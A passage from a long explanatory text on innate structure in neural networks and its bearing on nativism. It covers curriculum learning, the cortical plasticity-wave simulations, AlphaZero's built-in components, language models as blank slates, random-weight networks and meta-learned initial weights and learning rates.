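Rohde and Plaut's networks had initial weights between −1 and 1 instead of Elman's −0.001 and 0.001, a learning rate of 0.004 instead of 0.1, and a different measure of error. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show which difference mattered. It does suggest that Elman's network may have needed help with timing only because of its initial weights or choices made at the unit level. *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023) reports another suggestion that Rohde and Plaut made in 1999, that earlier studies may have stopped training the networks with complex input too soon.

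Starting small can still help in some cases. In *On learning an interpreted language with recurrent models* (2018), networks had to work out whom phrases such as "Ann's child's friend" referred to. In one set of runs, accuracy never exceeded 26 percent when examples of every length were available from the start, but it reached 100 percent when longer phrases were added gradually. Adding them too slowly or too fast hurt learning.

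Researchers have since tried the idea on Transformers, the design behind current language models, which normally have lossless access to all the preceding text. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers with various limits on memory. Some limits relaxed during training, as in Elman's simulation, and others tightened. Some of the models with changing limits did better on tests of grammar, but models with a constant limit were better at predicting how long people take to read each word, though no limit gave a statistically significant improvement over an ordinary Transformer on that task. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that a fixed limit helped language learning. Because a fixed limit is part of the architecture and never relaxes, that benefit can't come from starting small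 and growing.

There is better evidence that timing can produce a critical period, an age after which a language becomes harder to learn well. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found that language models trained in the usual way don't show one, but that they showed a more human-like pattern when the researchers artificially reduced their plasticity, or readiness to change, late in training. This refutes the claim that any successful learner will develop a critical period from experience alone. It is only weak evidence that children have a built-in schedule for losing plasticity, since they might lose it for reasons that don't apply to these models.

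### A wave of plasticity

Elman's other example concerns the adult cortex, where different regions do different jobs and the layout is much the same from person to person. Jeff Shrager and Mark Johnson asked whether timing could produce regional differences in tissue that starts out uniform. They built a 30-by-30 grid of units, each connected to its near neighbors and to two outside signals, A and B, which were randomly 0 or 1. The connections began with random strengths and changed by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the link between units that tend to be active together.

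When the whole grid learned at once, some units came to respond to A, some to B, some only to both together (AND), and some to either (OR). Many never responded. No unit learned "exclusive or" (XOR), which means responding only when exactly one signal is on. A Hebbian rule picks up correlations, and neither signal alone is correlated with XOR's output.

Shrager and Johnson then sent a wave of plasticity across the grid from left to right. In the first cycle, the leftmost column learned at full strength, the next at 86 percent, then 77, 66 and 53 percent, and so on down to zero. In the next cycle, the peak was one column further right. Each column settled into its function as the wave passed. The columns beyond it, which were still plastic, now received the settled outputs of their neighbors as well as A and B.

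With a slow wave, functions that combined A and B were the most common, and they became more common toward the right. When the wave moved three times as fast, functions of a single signal were the most common. Rebotier and Elman repeated the experiment and found that with a wave, a small percentage of units did learn XOR, mostly on the right. Those units could use earlier ones that already computed OR and AND, since XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false.

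The left and right sides had the same learning rule, the same kind of wiring and the same random start, so the schedule caused the difference between them. In effect, the wave is a learning rate that varies with place and time, like the region- and age-dependent settings on Byrnes's list of innate structure. It contains no information about XOR, but it has to move at a suitable speed, and even then few units learned the function. The simulation shows one way cortical regions could come to differ, but with only two binary signals and 900 units, it is much too simple to show that they do differ for this reason.

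### Does innate knowledge require preset synapses?

The philosopher Richard Samuels objected in 1998 that the neural evidence in *Rethinking Innateness* might have no bearing on representational nativism. The book assumes that an innate representation must be a preset pattern of synapses in a particular piece of cortex. Samuels called this view "tissue nativism" and distinguished it from "organism nativism", the view that the organism as a whole is built to develop the representation. If a transplanted piece of cortex takes on a new function, the tissue was not committed to its old one, but an undisturbed animal might still have developed the original function without learning it from experience.

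Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reply that organism nativism is too vague to be useful. They quote a definition, cited by Samuels, that calls a characteristic genetically determined if organisms with the same gene variants develop it in all standard environments. Depending on what counts as "standard", almost anything could qualify, even the belief that water is wet. They want a nativist to explain how the genome leads to the outcome, and they ask how the brain could contain the knowledge before experience if not in a set of synaptic strengths.

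Samuels seems right about what the transplant experiments can prove, since a trait can develop reliably in an undisturbed brain even if no piece of tissue is committed to it from the start. But anyone who claims that a child has usable knowledge before any relevant experience still has to face the question of how the brain holds it, because the brain must already be in a state that makes the knowledge usable. Development could produce that state without the genes listing every synapse, just as a short program can fill in a large table of numbers.

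The book's claim that there is no innate knowledge is also limited to higher-level knowledge and the cortex. A mouse's defensive reaction to a looming shape could depend on preset circuits elsewhere in the brain without contradicting it. In the book's model of imprinting, the process by which a chick becomes attached to an object, a "subcortical" part biases what a "cortical" part learns about.

### Knowledge and the tools for acquiring it

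Andy Clark's *What's knowledge anyway?* (1998) reviewed the book favorably but objected that representational and architectural innateness lie on a continuum. His earlier essay, *Minimal Rationalism* (1993), makes a fuller case, pointing out that a network has no separate store of facts for a processor to consult. Its weights both encode what it knows and turn input into output. In the frozen learner, for example, a connection whose weight is fixed at 0 is the same as no connection.

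Clark also argues that different interventions can have the same effect. One network learned to calculate the day of the week for a given date when its designer divided it into three subnetworks, one for each part of the problem, but an undivided network failed on the same data. Setting weights by hand can also divide a problem, by sending certain inputs to certain units, and so can ordering the training data, as in Elman's five phases. Clark thinks the choice between presetting weights and presetting architecture is mostly about how general the built-in information is.

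Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues answer that Clark's continuum blurs the difference between knowing something in advance and having the tools to discover it. They distinguish domain-relevant from domain-specific systems. A network with feedback connections is domain-relevant for language because it handles sequences well, but it can also process other things. If it competes with other networks for input, it may come to process most of the speech and become domain-specific through what it learns. They admit that the distinction would blur if any activity at all drove the weights to one fixed target, but they say nobody has shown a cortical system for cognition that works this way.

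Bates and colleagues describe a possible example from brain injury. In most adults, certain kinds of damage to the left hemisphere permanently impair language. Children whose left temporal region is damaged very early in life develop spoken vocabulary and grammar more slowly, but researchers can no longer detect the difference by the time the children are seven. Bates and colleagues suggest that the region starts out good at extracting fine perceptual detail, from pictures as well as speech, and that this advantage normally leads it to specialize in language.

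Clark objected that a bias may have evolved because it helped with language, and could then reasonably be called language-specific even if it affects other skills. The authors' distinction depends on what a system can learn, regardless of why it evolved. They also warn against inferring a specialized mechanism from a specialized result. Turkish case endings look like Hungarian ones and nothing like chess, and a Turkish speaker must have some representation of them, but neither fact shows whether the process that learned them was dedicated to language.

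The preset and tied learners show a real difference between knowledge and tools. Clark's equivalences don't remove it, because they hold only for a particular task and the expected data. But knowledge of one thing can serve as a tool for learning about another. Clark describes a possible innate detector for three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth. If faces make up 10 percent of what a baby sees, they might make up 99 percent of what a circuit receives through the detector, and the circuit could then learn to recognize them. The detector would contain crude content about blobs, but everything the baby knew about individual faces would come from experience.

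The taxonomy's top row, which treats weights set before learning as representations, is more problematic. Clark describes a simulation by Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi, who co-wrote *Rethinking Innateness*, in which organisms had to learn to move toward food. Each had a movement network and a teaching network, which supplied the target outputs that trained the movement network. The organisms that ate the most reproduced, passing on the weights they had inherited with small random changes. After about 20 generations of 100 organisms each, the organisms were finding food successfully.

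When Nolfi and Parisi prevented an evolved movement network from learning, it performed very badly, so it had inherited no usable skill. Yet when they replaced its initial weights with random ones and let it learn, it never learned to approach food. The network needed its inherited weights in order to learn, but they weren't knowledge in the sense the authors intended. "Weights set before learning" can therefore mean either content that is useful at once or a starting point that only makes learning possible. The taxonomy works as a list of places where a constraint can act, but finding a constraint in the weights doesn't establish that it is knowledge.

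The teaching network is hard to place for another reason. It had inherited weights, like anything in the top row, but it contributed a training signal, and the table has no row for that. It could guide the organism to food fairly well on its own, but when Nolfi and Parisi let it control movement directly, the organism ate about 150 fewer items in a lifetime than when the teaching network trained the movement network. Clark's explanation is that the best target for teaching a network is not always the best action to take at that moment.

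## What does a network that learns "from nothing" start with?

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this as learning "tabula rasa", starting from random play with no knowledge of each game except its rules. Within 24 hours AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games, and lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a world-champion program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, still uses the phrase. Whether it is fair depends on what DeepMind set up before the first game.

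AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then plays out sequences of moves from that position. It favors moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often, and it uses v to judge the positions it reaches. After 800 of these trials, the share that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move. At the end of the game the rules give the actual result, z. Training changes the weights θ to reduce

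(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second gets smaller as the network's probabilities approach those of the search, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. So the network learns from both the result and the search. Because its weights start out random, both of its outputs are meaningless at first.

### An inventory of AlphaZero

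Silver and colleagues list all the game-specific knowledge AlphaZero starts with. Its inputs and outputs match the grid of the board. Its search uses the exact rules to determine which position follows a move, when a game is over and who has won. The program's encoding of positions and moves is also based on the rules, and includes inputs for castling rights and repeated positions. The typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random exploration. Chess and shogi games count as draws if they exceed a maximum length based on how long games usually last.

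That list covers only knowledge of the games. The table adds general machinery such as the tree search and the learning rule.

| Built-in item | Kind |
|---|---|
| Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights across the board | Architecture |
| Coding of positions and moves | Architecture, different for each game |
| Initial weights | Random, with no content |
| Rules of the game | Prespecified content |
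| Tree search | A procedure outside the network, which also supplies a training signal |
| Result of −1, 0 or +1 | Training signal |
| Gradient descent | Learning rule |
| Learning rate (0.2, falling in three steps to 0.0002), exploration noise, 800 trials per move, maximum game length | Hyperparameters |

The rules are the only item that is clearly prespecified content. The network learns from scratch in Byrnes's sense, since its outputs are useless before training. But because the whole program has the rules, it never makes an illegal move, and even with an untrained network it should usually find a checkmate that is one move away. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, so 800 trials are enough to try them all, and the rules score the checkmate as a win.

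DeepMind also left a substantial amount of chess knowledge out of AlphaZero. Stockfish had hand-designed measures of material, pawn structure and king safety, a book of openings, and a table of perfect moves for positions with few pieces. AlphaZero had none of these, and during training it came to play the 12 most common human openings without being given them. "Tabula rasa" reasonably describes this contrast with Stockfish, but not the program as a whole.

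Some of the built-in structure mattered little. The chess version represents its 4,672 possible moves as a stack of 73 grids, each the size of the board. When Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves instead, the final result was almost identical and training was only slightly slower. AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, AlphaGo Zero, had also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board produces an equivalent position. AlphaZero dropped this because chess has no such symmetry, yet it still won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The two programs differed in other ways too, so this is only rough evidence that using the symmetry was unnecessary.

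The result of each game is a single number, but it determines the program's goal. If DeepMind had swapped the values for a win (+1) and a loss (−1), the program would have learned to lose with the same architecture, rules and search. A system can therefore have a lot of innate structure but no goal until someone chooses the training signal.

### Marcus's argument for innate machinery

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four things:

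cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, and a would be close to nothing, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward. Marcus argues that AlphaZero and its predecessors don't come close to this. DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search, the convolution, the board and the rules. They also decided to use rotations and reflections for Go but not for chess, which took human knowledge of both games.

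Marcus compares these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games. It received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible moves of a joystick with a fire button. It had no built-in rules and no tree search, so it was much closer to a blank slate. Marcus suspects that this system would have failed at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo's success shows the power of building in the right things. His suspicion is plausible, but he had no experiment to support it.

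MuZero, a later DeepMind program, reached a similar level without using the rules to simulate moves, because it learned its own model for looking ahead. But it kept the tree search and the convolution, so most of the items on Marcus's list were still built in.

Marcus argues that nativism was always partly about learning mechanisms. AlphaZero's random initial weights would count against nativism if it meant a belief in inborn facts, as people often assume. Chomsky proposed that children have a "language acquisition device", an innate mechanism for learning language, and Pinker and Marcus have likewise argued that much of what is innate makes learning possible. Marcus adds that nativists have long thought people need innate machinery for handling tree structures to learn language, and that DeepMind had to build tree search into its programs.

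This makes nativism easier to defend but less distinctive. Marcus accepts that *a* can never be zero, so by this standard everyone is a nativist to some degree. Marcus places Elman close to the blank-slate view, yet *Rethinking Innateness* argues for innate constraints on architecture and timing. The two sides disagree about how specific the innate machinery is to language, objects or any other subject. AlphaZero's tree search is weak evidence on that question, because searching through possible moves and parsing a sentence use trees differently.

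*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) uses a small example to show how much the starting point matters. A plain multilayer network learns to copy binary numbers such as 0010 and 1010, all of which end in 0. It then copies 1110 correctly, but when given 1111 it typically outputs 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every training example and nothing in the architecture connects that digit with the others. The untied learner in the two-weight example has the same problem, and sharing weights across the positions would solve it. A person immediately infers that the rule is "copy the input", but the training examples fit "round down to an even number" equally well, and under that rule the network's answer would be correct.

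Marcus wants AI systems to start with frameworks for space, time and causality, because a learner with fewer possibilities to consider can learn the rest more easily. He also argued in 2020 that systems with little built in had failed to reason reliably even when companies gave them enormous amounts of data. In one of his examples, GPT-2, an early language model, placed clothes left at a dry cleaner's "at my mom's house". Current models answer such questions easily, so that part of his argument is out of date. The argument that good built-in structure reduces the amount of data needed doesn't depend on those failures.

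### How much innateness is in three lines of code?

Marcus debated Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, at New York University in October 2017. Marcus had listed ten things that an AI system might need at the start, including representations of objects, causality, and a distinction between a kind of thing and its individual examples. By Marcus's account, LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate. One of them was translational invariance, which is the property engineers use convolution to provide.

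LeCun explained his position more fully in a 2018 discussion with the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning. The moderator, Abigail See, reports in *deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018) that LeCun called built-in structure a "necessary evil", because any assumption is wrong for at least some of the data. He said a similar network without convolution would work just as well but take longer to train. He pointed out that the brain learns to detect edges, as convolutional networks do, without sharing weights between positions. Manning called structure a "necessary good" that lets a system learn more from less data.

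LeCun's claim about training time is right only if there is enough data. Li and colleagues proved that a network without convolution can need far more examples than one with it. AlphaZero can generate as many games as its computers have time to play, so needing more examples mostly means needing more time. A young animal can't generate more encounters with predators to learn from, and it may not survive the ones it has.

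The best-known defense of convolution came from another pioneer of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio, in a debate with Marcus in December 2019. According to Marcus, Bengio said that building in convolution was acceptable because it took only "three lines of code", but he was wary of anything that took more than a few bits of information to specify. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, which Bengio co-wrote, similarly hypothesizes that a few principles might explain intelligence better than a long list of special tricks. But it also proposes adding several biases to deep learning, including a preference for explaining a change in the data by an intervention on only a few variables. So Bengio and Marcus both want more built-in structure than most networks have, but Bengio wants that structure to take little information to specify.

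Marcus replied that he wouldn't worry so much about how many bits it takes to describe built-in structure. He noted that over 90 percent of human genes are active in the development of the brain, and that a modest number of genes can specify a complex structure. Computers have far more storage than the genome, so there is even less reason to save bits in AI. Marcus thinks researchers should look for the built-in structure that helps most with later learning, however long its description.

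LeCun, Bengio and Marcus measure innateness differently. In his remark, Bengio measures it by the length of the description. LeCun's position suggests measuring it by what a system could not eventually learn for itself, and Marcus measures it by how much the structure improves learning. These measures can give very different answers. Sharing one weight across a thousand positions takes no more code than sharing it across ten, but it saves far more training examples. A million random initial weights would take a long file to write out exactly, but they give the network no information about its task.

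Goyal and Bengio also describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise", which suggests measuring a bias by the number of examples it replaces. This is probably the most useful measure for comparing learners, and experimenters can estimate it by training two networks that differ only in that bias. The estimate applies only to a particular task, so no single number can measure how much innate structure AlphaZero has. For example, building in the symmetries of the Go board saves examples in Go but would mislead a network learning chess.

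LeCun's own proposal also has something built in. He and Manning agreed that reward should ideally be innate, meaning that a system should treat a correct understanding of the world as its own reward. LeCun suggested that systems learn by constantly predicting "everything from everything". That would move the built-in part from the architecture to the training signal, which has no separate variable in Marcus's equation.

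### Are language models blank slates?

A language model usually starts from random weights and learns by predicting words in a large body of text. It learns to produce grammatical sentences without being given a grammar. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that this undermines almost all of linguists' strong claims for the innateness of language. Millière (2024) reviews the evidence in *Language Models as Models of Language* and finds that conclusion premature. Transformers have inductive biases, but these are not specific to language.

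Chomsky and others have objected that language models would learn "impossible" languages, which break the principles of human grammar, just as easily as real ones. In 2020, Mitchell and Bowers found that an older kind of network could learn subject-verb agreement even in languages with reversed or shuffled word order. But in 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, and the models predicted ordinary English best. They did worst when the words were in random order, which is harder for any learner to predict. They also did worse than on English when the words were rearranged by a fixed rule. Since a fixed rule adds no randomness, this suggests that Transformers have some bias toward the kind of order found in real languages. The bias may not be specific to language, because a general preference for connections between nearby items could have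 the same effect.

The amount of data is a more serious problem for the comparison with children. Models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 learned from hundreds of billions or trillions of words, ten thousand to a hundred thousand times what a child hears. Researchers have therefore trained small models on more realistic amounts. In the first BabyLM Challenge, a competition with a limit of 100 million words, the best model scored only about 3 percent below people on a test of grammatical judgment. But when Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words of speech to children, the networks failed to learn how English forms yes/no questions. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. The networks tended to rely on word order or particular words instead of sentence structure.

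We learn more from a success in such an experiment than from a failure. If a model with no built-in grammar learns a construction from as much data as a child gets, then grammar-specific knowledge isn't necessary for learning it, though this doesn't show that children learn it the same way. If the model fails, children might still manage without innate grammar, since they can see what people are talking about and get responses when they speak.

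Other experiments change a network's biases to see which ones help it learn language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained Transformers first on artificial languages with different structures and then on English. Structures with and without recursion, the nesting of one phrase inside another, both helped. The most useful structure let dependencies cross instead of nesting, even though many linguists regard recursion as central to human language. McCoy and Griffiths used many artificial languages to give a network's initial weights the biases of a much more structured model, and the network then learned some aspects of English syntax better than standard networks did. These results support the idea that language learning needs a good starting point, but they leave open whether evolution gave humans one designed for language.

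### What can a network do with random weights?

Before training, AlphaZero's network and a language model both have random weights and no useful skills. This is typical, but how well an untrained network performs depends on its architecture, and some networks with random weights have done surprisingly well in experiments.

*Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) searched for architectures that could perform a task without weight training. The search began with networks that had only a few connections. It scored each network by giving all its connections the same weight and averaging its performance over six values of that weight, from −2 to 2. It then made new networks from the best ones by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing how a unit responds to its input. Among networks with similar scores, the search favored simpler ones.

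Three of the tasks were swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving a simulated race car. The table gives average scores over 100 trials for the networks the search found and for standard designs.

| Task and network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
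| Pole: standard | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking: searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking: standard | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Racing: searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Racing: standard | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

When all its connections shared one random weight, the network found by search for the pole task scored more than half as much as it did after full training, while the standard network scored almost nothing. The searched network did well because of its wiring. For example, the input for the cart's position passes through units that reverse its sign, so the network pushes the cart right when it is left of center, and this works over a wide range of connection strengths. Another searched network, tested on recognizing handwritten digits, averaged 82 percent accuracy with a random shared weight and reached 92 percent with the best shared weight. Guessing would give about 10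 percent, and a standard convolutional network with trained weights reaches over 99 percent.

But "random weights" here means a single random value shared by every connection. When Gaier and Ha gave each connection its own random weight, the pole score fell from 515 to 57. They had originally tried to find networks that worked with separate random weights, and once thought they had succeeded, but then found that a bug was setting all the weights to the same random value.

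The networks' skill also came from information from the task. For the pole task, the search ran for 1,024 generations of 192 networks each and selected them by their scores. The racing network also used a separate, already trained network that compressed the image of the track. The search played the role that evolution plays for a newborn foal, so each finished network had its skill before any learning of its own. This skill is prespecified content, but almost all of it is in the wiring rather than the weights, so it falls outside what *Rethinking Innateness* calls knowledge.

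Later work used random weights differently. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), each connection in a standard network has its own random weight, which stays fixed. Training adjusts a score for each connection, and the network uses only the connections with the highest scores. The scores are still learned from data, and the selected connections suit only the random weights they came with. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) keeps both the connections and their random weights fixed and evolves the units. With 396 adjustable numbers, its best network scored 892 on the pole task. Both methods put information about the task into the network without changing the weights.

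The "deep image prior" of Ulyanov and colleagues (2018) is a case of bias without content. It restores a damaged photograph using a convolutional network with random initial weights, which the method adjusts to reproduce that photograph. People sometimes call the network untrained because the method uses no other photographs. The network reproduces the smooth, repeated structure of natural images before it reproduces noise, so stopping early gives a cleaner picture. The architecture favors natural-looking images but contains no information about the scene in the photograph.

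### A face-selective unit is not a face detector

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for signs of innate face recognition in AlexNet, a convolutional network. They gave it random weights, removed the layers that classify images, and recorded how the remaining units responded to faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last remaining layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other images.

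With that many units and a probability threshold of 0.001, about 43 would pass the test by luck, so chance alone doesn't explain 250. The units also responded more strongly to faces in new sets of images, and much less to faces with the parts scrambled. Very few of the units were in the first two layers and more were in the later ones, which suggests that several layers of processing are necessary. Changing the spread of the random weights made little difference.

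Units that prefer faces don't show that the network starts out knowing about faces. Baek and colleagues also found units that preferred other kinds of object, such as flowers. A large network with random weights computes thousands of different combinations of its input, and some of them seem likely, by chance, to respond more to almost any category with a distinctive overall shape. The architecture makes such units likely, but it doesn't single out faces.

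A system that detects faces must also respond differently to faces than to other things. To find the face-selective units, Baek and colleagues had to show the network images they had already sorted into faces and other things. They report that these units enable the network to perform a face-detection task, which shows that the units' activity contains the information needed to detect faces. But nothing in the random weights identifies those units or connects them to a response. In Gaier and Ha's pole network, by contrast, the wiring runs from the input to the force on the cart.

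The same gap matters for explaining why monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer to look at them. Random wiring might provide cells that respond to faces, but the preference also requires a connection from those cells to the systems that control attention or movement. In a network like this one, each new set of random weights would put the face-selective units in different places, so a connection fixed in advance could not reliably reach them.

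## Can one bias be built into architecture, initial weights or learning rate?

The tied learner in the two-weight example learns x₁ + x₂ from a single example because its architecture gives both inputs the same weight. Initial weights can have the same effect in a network with no tied weights. Suppose a learner outputs

v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)

and starts with u₁ = u₂ = 1 and v = 0, so that its output is 0 whatever the input. The training example is again (1, 0) with target 1, and the learning rate is 1, so the error is 1. Gradient descent changes v by the error times the sum in brackets, which comes to 1. It changes each u by the error times v times that u's input, which comes to 0 because v is still 0. After this one update the learner outputs x₁ + x₂, so it also gets (0, 1) right.

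The starting weights contained only the assumption that both inputs count equally, and the training example determined how much they count. If the target had been −3, the same update would have produced −3(x₁ + x₂). If u₁ and u₂ had started at 1 and −1, the original example would have led to x₁ − x₂. Initial weights can therefore carry a bias without content, as the inherited weights did in Nolfi and Parisi's simulation.

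The learning rates determine how long this bias lasts. Once v is no longer 0, further examples can change u₁ and u₂ separately, so the bias is preferential and enough data can overturn it. If the learning rates of u₁ and u₂ are 0, only v can change. The bias is then exclusive, and the learner behaves exactly like the tied one from the first example onward.

### Searching for a starting point

It is easy to choose three weights by hand, but not thousands. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method, known as MAML, that searches for good initial weights automatically. It needs a family of related tasks and repeats four steps:

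1. Pick a few tasks at random.
2. For each task, copy the current initial weights and update the copy using a handful of training examples.
3. Measure the error of each updated copy on other examples from the same task.
4. Adjust the initial weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the total of these errors.

Step 2 is the inner loop, which is ordinary learning. The outer loop repeats all four steps and changes the starting point for that learning.

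MAML uses one learning rate for every weight in the inner loop, and the experimenter usually picks it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, extended the search to the learning rates. Their inner update is

θ' = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ).

Here θ is the list of initial weights, and ∇L(θ) is the slope of the training error with respect to each weight. α is a list of learning rates, one per weight, and ⊙ means that each rate multiplies the slope for its own weight. The outer loop searches for the θ and α that give θ' the lowest average error on new examples. Because the learning rates can differ between weights, the update can point in a different direction from an ordinary gradient descent step.

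The outer loop scores only the updated weights θ', so the initial weights θ can give bad answers on every task as long as one update makes the answers good. Finn and colleagues illustrated this with tasks in which a small network had to reproduce a sine wave from a few of its points. Each wave had its own height and horizontal shift. For comparison, they trained a second network in the ordinary way on the same family of waves, then fine-tuned it on a few points from a new wave.

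With only five points, the meta-learned network adapted well and the comparison network failed. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the meta-learned network could fill in the other half. Both networks had learned from the same kind of data, but ordinary training rewards a network for answering correctly straight away. Because different waves require different outputs for the same input, the best a network can do without information about which wave it is fitting is output an average. Meta-learning instead rewarded initial weights that were easy to correct, so those weights came to reflect what all the waves have in common.

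Finn and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run forward or backward, depending on which direction earned the reward. The right direction differed between tasks, so the initial weights could not contain it. Starting from meta-learned weights, however, the robot adapted within two or three updates, much faster than from random weights or from weights produced by ordinary training on all the tasks. The reward determined which direction the robot learned to run, and the initial weights affected how quickly it learned.

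The learning rates matter too. On a similar set of sine waves, Li, Zhou and colleagues got lower errors by searching for initial weights and learning rates together than with MAML, which searches only for initial weights. MAML's errors went up when they raised its fixed learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1.

### Four architectures and three kinds of task

Bencomo and colleagues used Meta-SGD to test whether very different architectures can carry the same bias equally well. They meta-trained 430 models of four designs: plain multilayer networks, convolutional networks, Transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of it). For each design, they tried 16 combinations of depth and width, chose the one that performed best on unseen tasks, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The meta-learned networks got one update on each new task, while networks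 of the same designs with random initial weights got up to 200 updates from a standard optimizer.

In the first kind of task, the networks had to learn a concept such as "red and small" from labeled examples. The 16 possible objects differed in color, shape, size and pattern, and the networks received them either as pictures or as strings of four bits. After seeing ten labeled objects, networks with random initial weights reached between 78 and 86 percent accuracy, depending on the design and the form of the input. The meta-learned networks all reached 94 or 95 percent. Meta-learning almost removed the differences between designs, though under ideal conditions, since the new concepts came from the same source as those in meta-training.

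The second kind of task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A network was given five drawings of each of 20 characters from alphabets not used in its meta-training, then had to classify new drawings of the same characters. Guessing would give a score of 0.05. Bencomo and colleagues used 30 alphabets for meta-training, then repeated the experiment with subsets of them. The table includes the results for meta-training on 12 ancient alphabets and on 5 European ones.

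| Architecture | Random initial weights, 200 updates | Meta-learned, all 30 alphabets | Meta-learned, ancient only | Meta-learned, European only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer | 0.285 | 0.753 | 0.601 | 0.753 |
| Convolutional | 0.736 | 0.949 | 0.898 | 0.948 |
| LSTM | 0.083 | 0.260 | 0.107 | 0.256 |
| Transformer | 0.119 | 0.896 | 0.554 | 0.896 |

With random initial weights, the Transformer was barely better than guessing, and the convolutional network did far better than the others. After meta-learning, both the Transformer and the plain network outperformed the randomly initialized convolutional network, the Transformer by a wide margin and the plain network slightly. So initial weights and learning rates can replace much of what convolution provides.

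The replacement requires earlier training. The meta-learned Transformer got its bias from practicing on a large number of similar tasks with other alphabets. The convolutional network started with random weights and trained only on the 100 drawings of the new characters. Its bias came from its architecture, which engineers designed using some knowledge of images.

The source of the bias also affects how widely it applies. When only ancient alphabets were available for meta-training, the Transformer lost more than a third of its score and the convolutional network lost about a twentieth. This is probably because convolution assumes that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image, which holds for every script. The Transformer had to learn what scripts have in common from the ones it was given, and some of what it learned seems to have applied only to those.

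The number of alphabets doesn't explain the drop, since networks meta-trained on just the five European ones did about as well as those trained on all 30. It isn't clear why. The scores for the plain network and the Transformer are identical to three decimal places in the two conditions, which is surprising for networks trained on different data.

The LSTM is the clearest sign that architecture still matters. Meta-learning roughly tripled its score, but only to 0.260. Bencomo and colleagues describe architecture as a weak constraint on what a network can do, but that description fits their other three designs much better than the LSTM. They also report that designs with better results from random weights tend to benefit more from meta-learning. The Transformer is an exception on Omniglot, where it started behind the plain network and finished well ahead.

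In the third kind of task, modular arithmetic, a network had to use noisy examples to work out the remainder when any whole number from 0 to 99 is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. In one version, meta-training used odd moduli up to 40 and the test used even ones. With 20 examples, the meta-learned networks had mean squared errors of about 0.9 to 2.5 on the new moduli, compared with 5 to 35 for networks that took ten updates from random weights.

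In the other version, meta-training used moduli from 1 to 20 and the test used 21 to 40, and every architecture failed. The meta-learned networks' errors were below 0.3 on the training moduli but between 60 and 99 on the new ones, where always guessing the average remainder would give an error of roughly 80. Networks that took ten updates from random weights did better than the meta-learned networks in every case.

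The worst result came from an LSTM that read the numbers as bits. Even with a noisy example for every number from 0 to 99, its error was 113, while the same design with random initial weights reached 22 in ten updates. Outside the familiar range, a bias that had helped within it was worse than no such bias. When Bencomo and colleagues plotted the answers of an LSTM that read the numbers as images, the curves resembled those for the smaller moduli from meta-training, even though the examples clearly showed a different pattern.

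These experiments don't separate initial weights from learning rates, because Meta-SGD searched for both together. The paper's title mentions only initial weights, but some of the improvement may be due to the rates. Testing the meta-learned rates with random initial weights, and the meta-learned initial weights with rates that were not meta-learned, would show how much each contributes.

### Can initial weights hold a prior?

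In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to put one precisely defined bias into a network's initial weights. The bias was a Bayesian prior, which is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. They took it from a symbolic model by Yang and Piantadosi, which defines artificial languages by combining simple operations and assigns higher probability to shorter definitions. Given the strings a, aa and aaa, the model infers that any number of a's is allowed, because that rule is simpler than a list of the three strings. The model generalizes well from very little data, but it has to search through possible definitions, which is impractical for natural languages.

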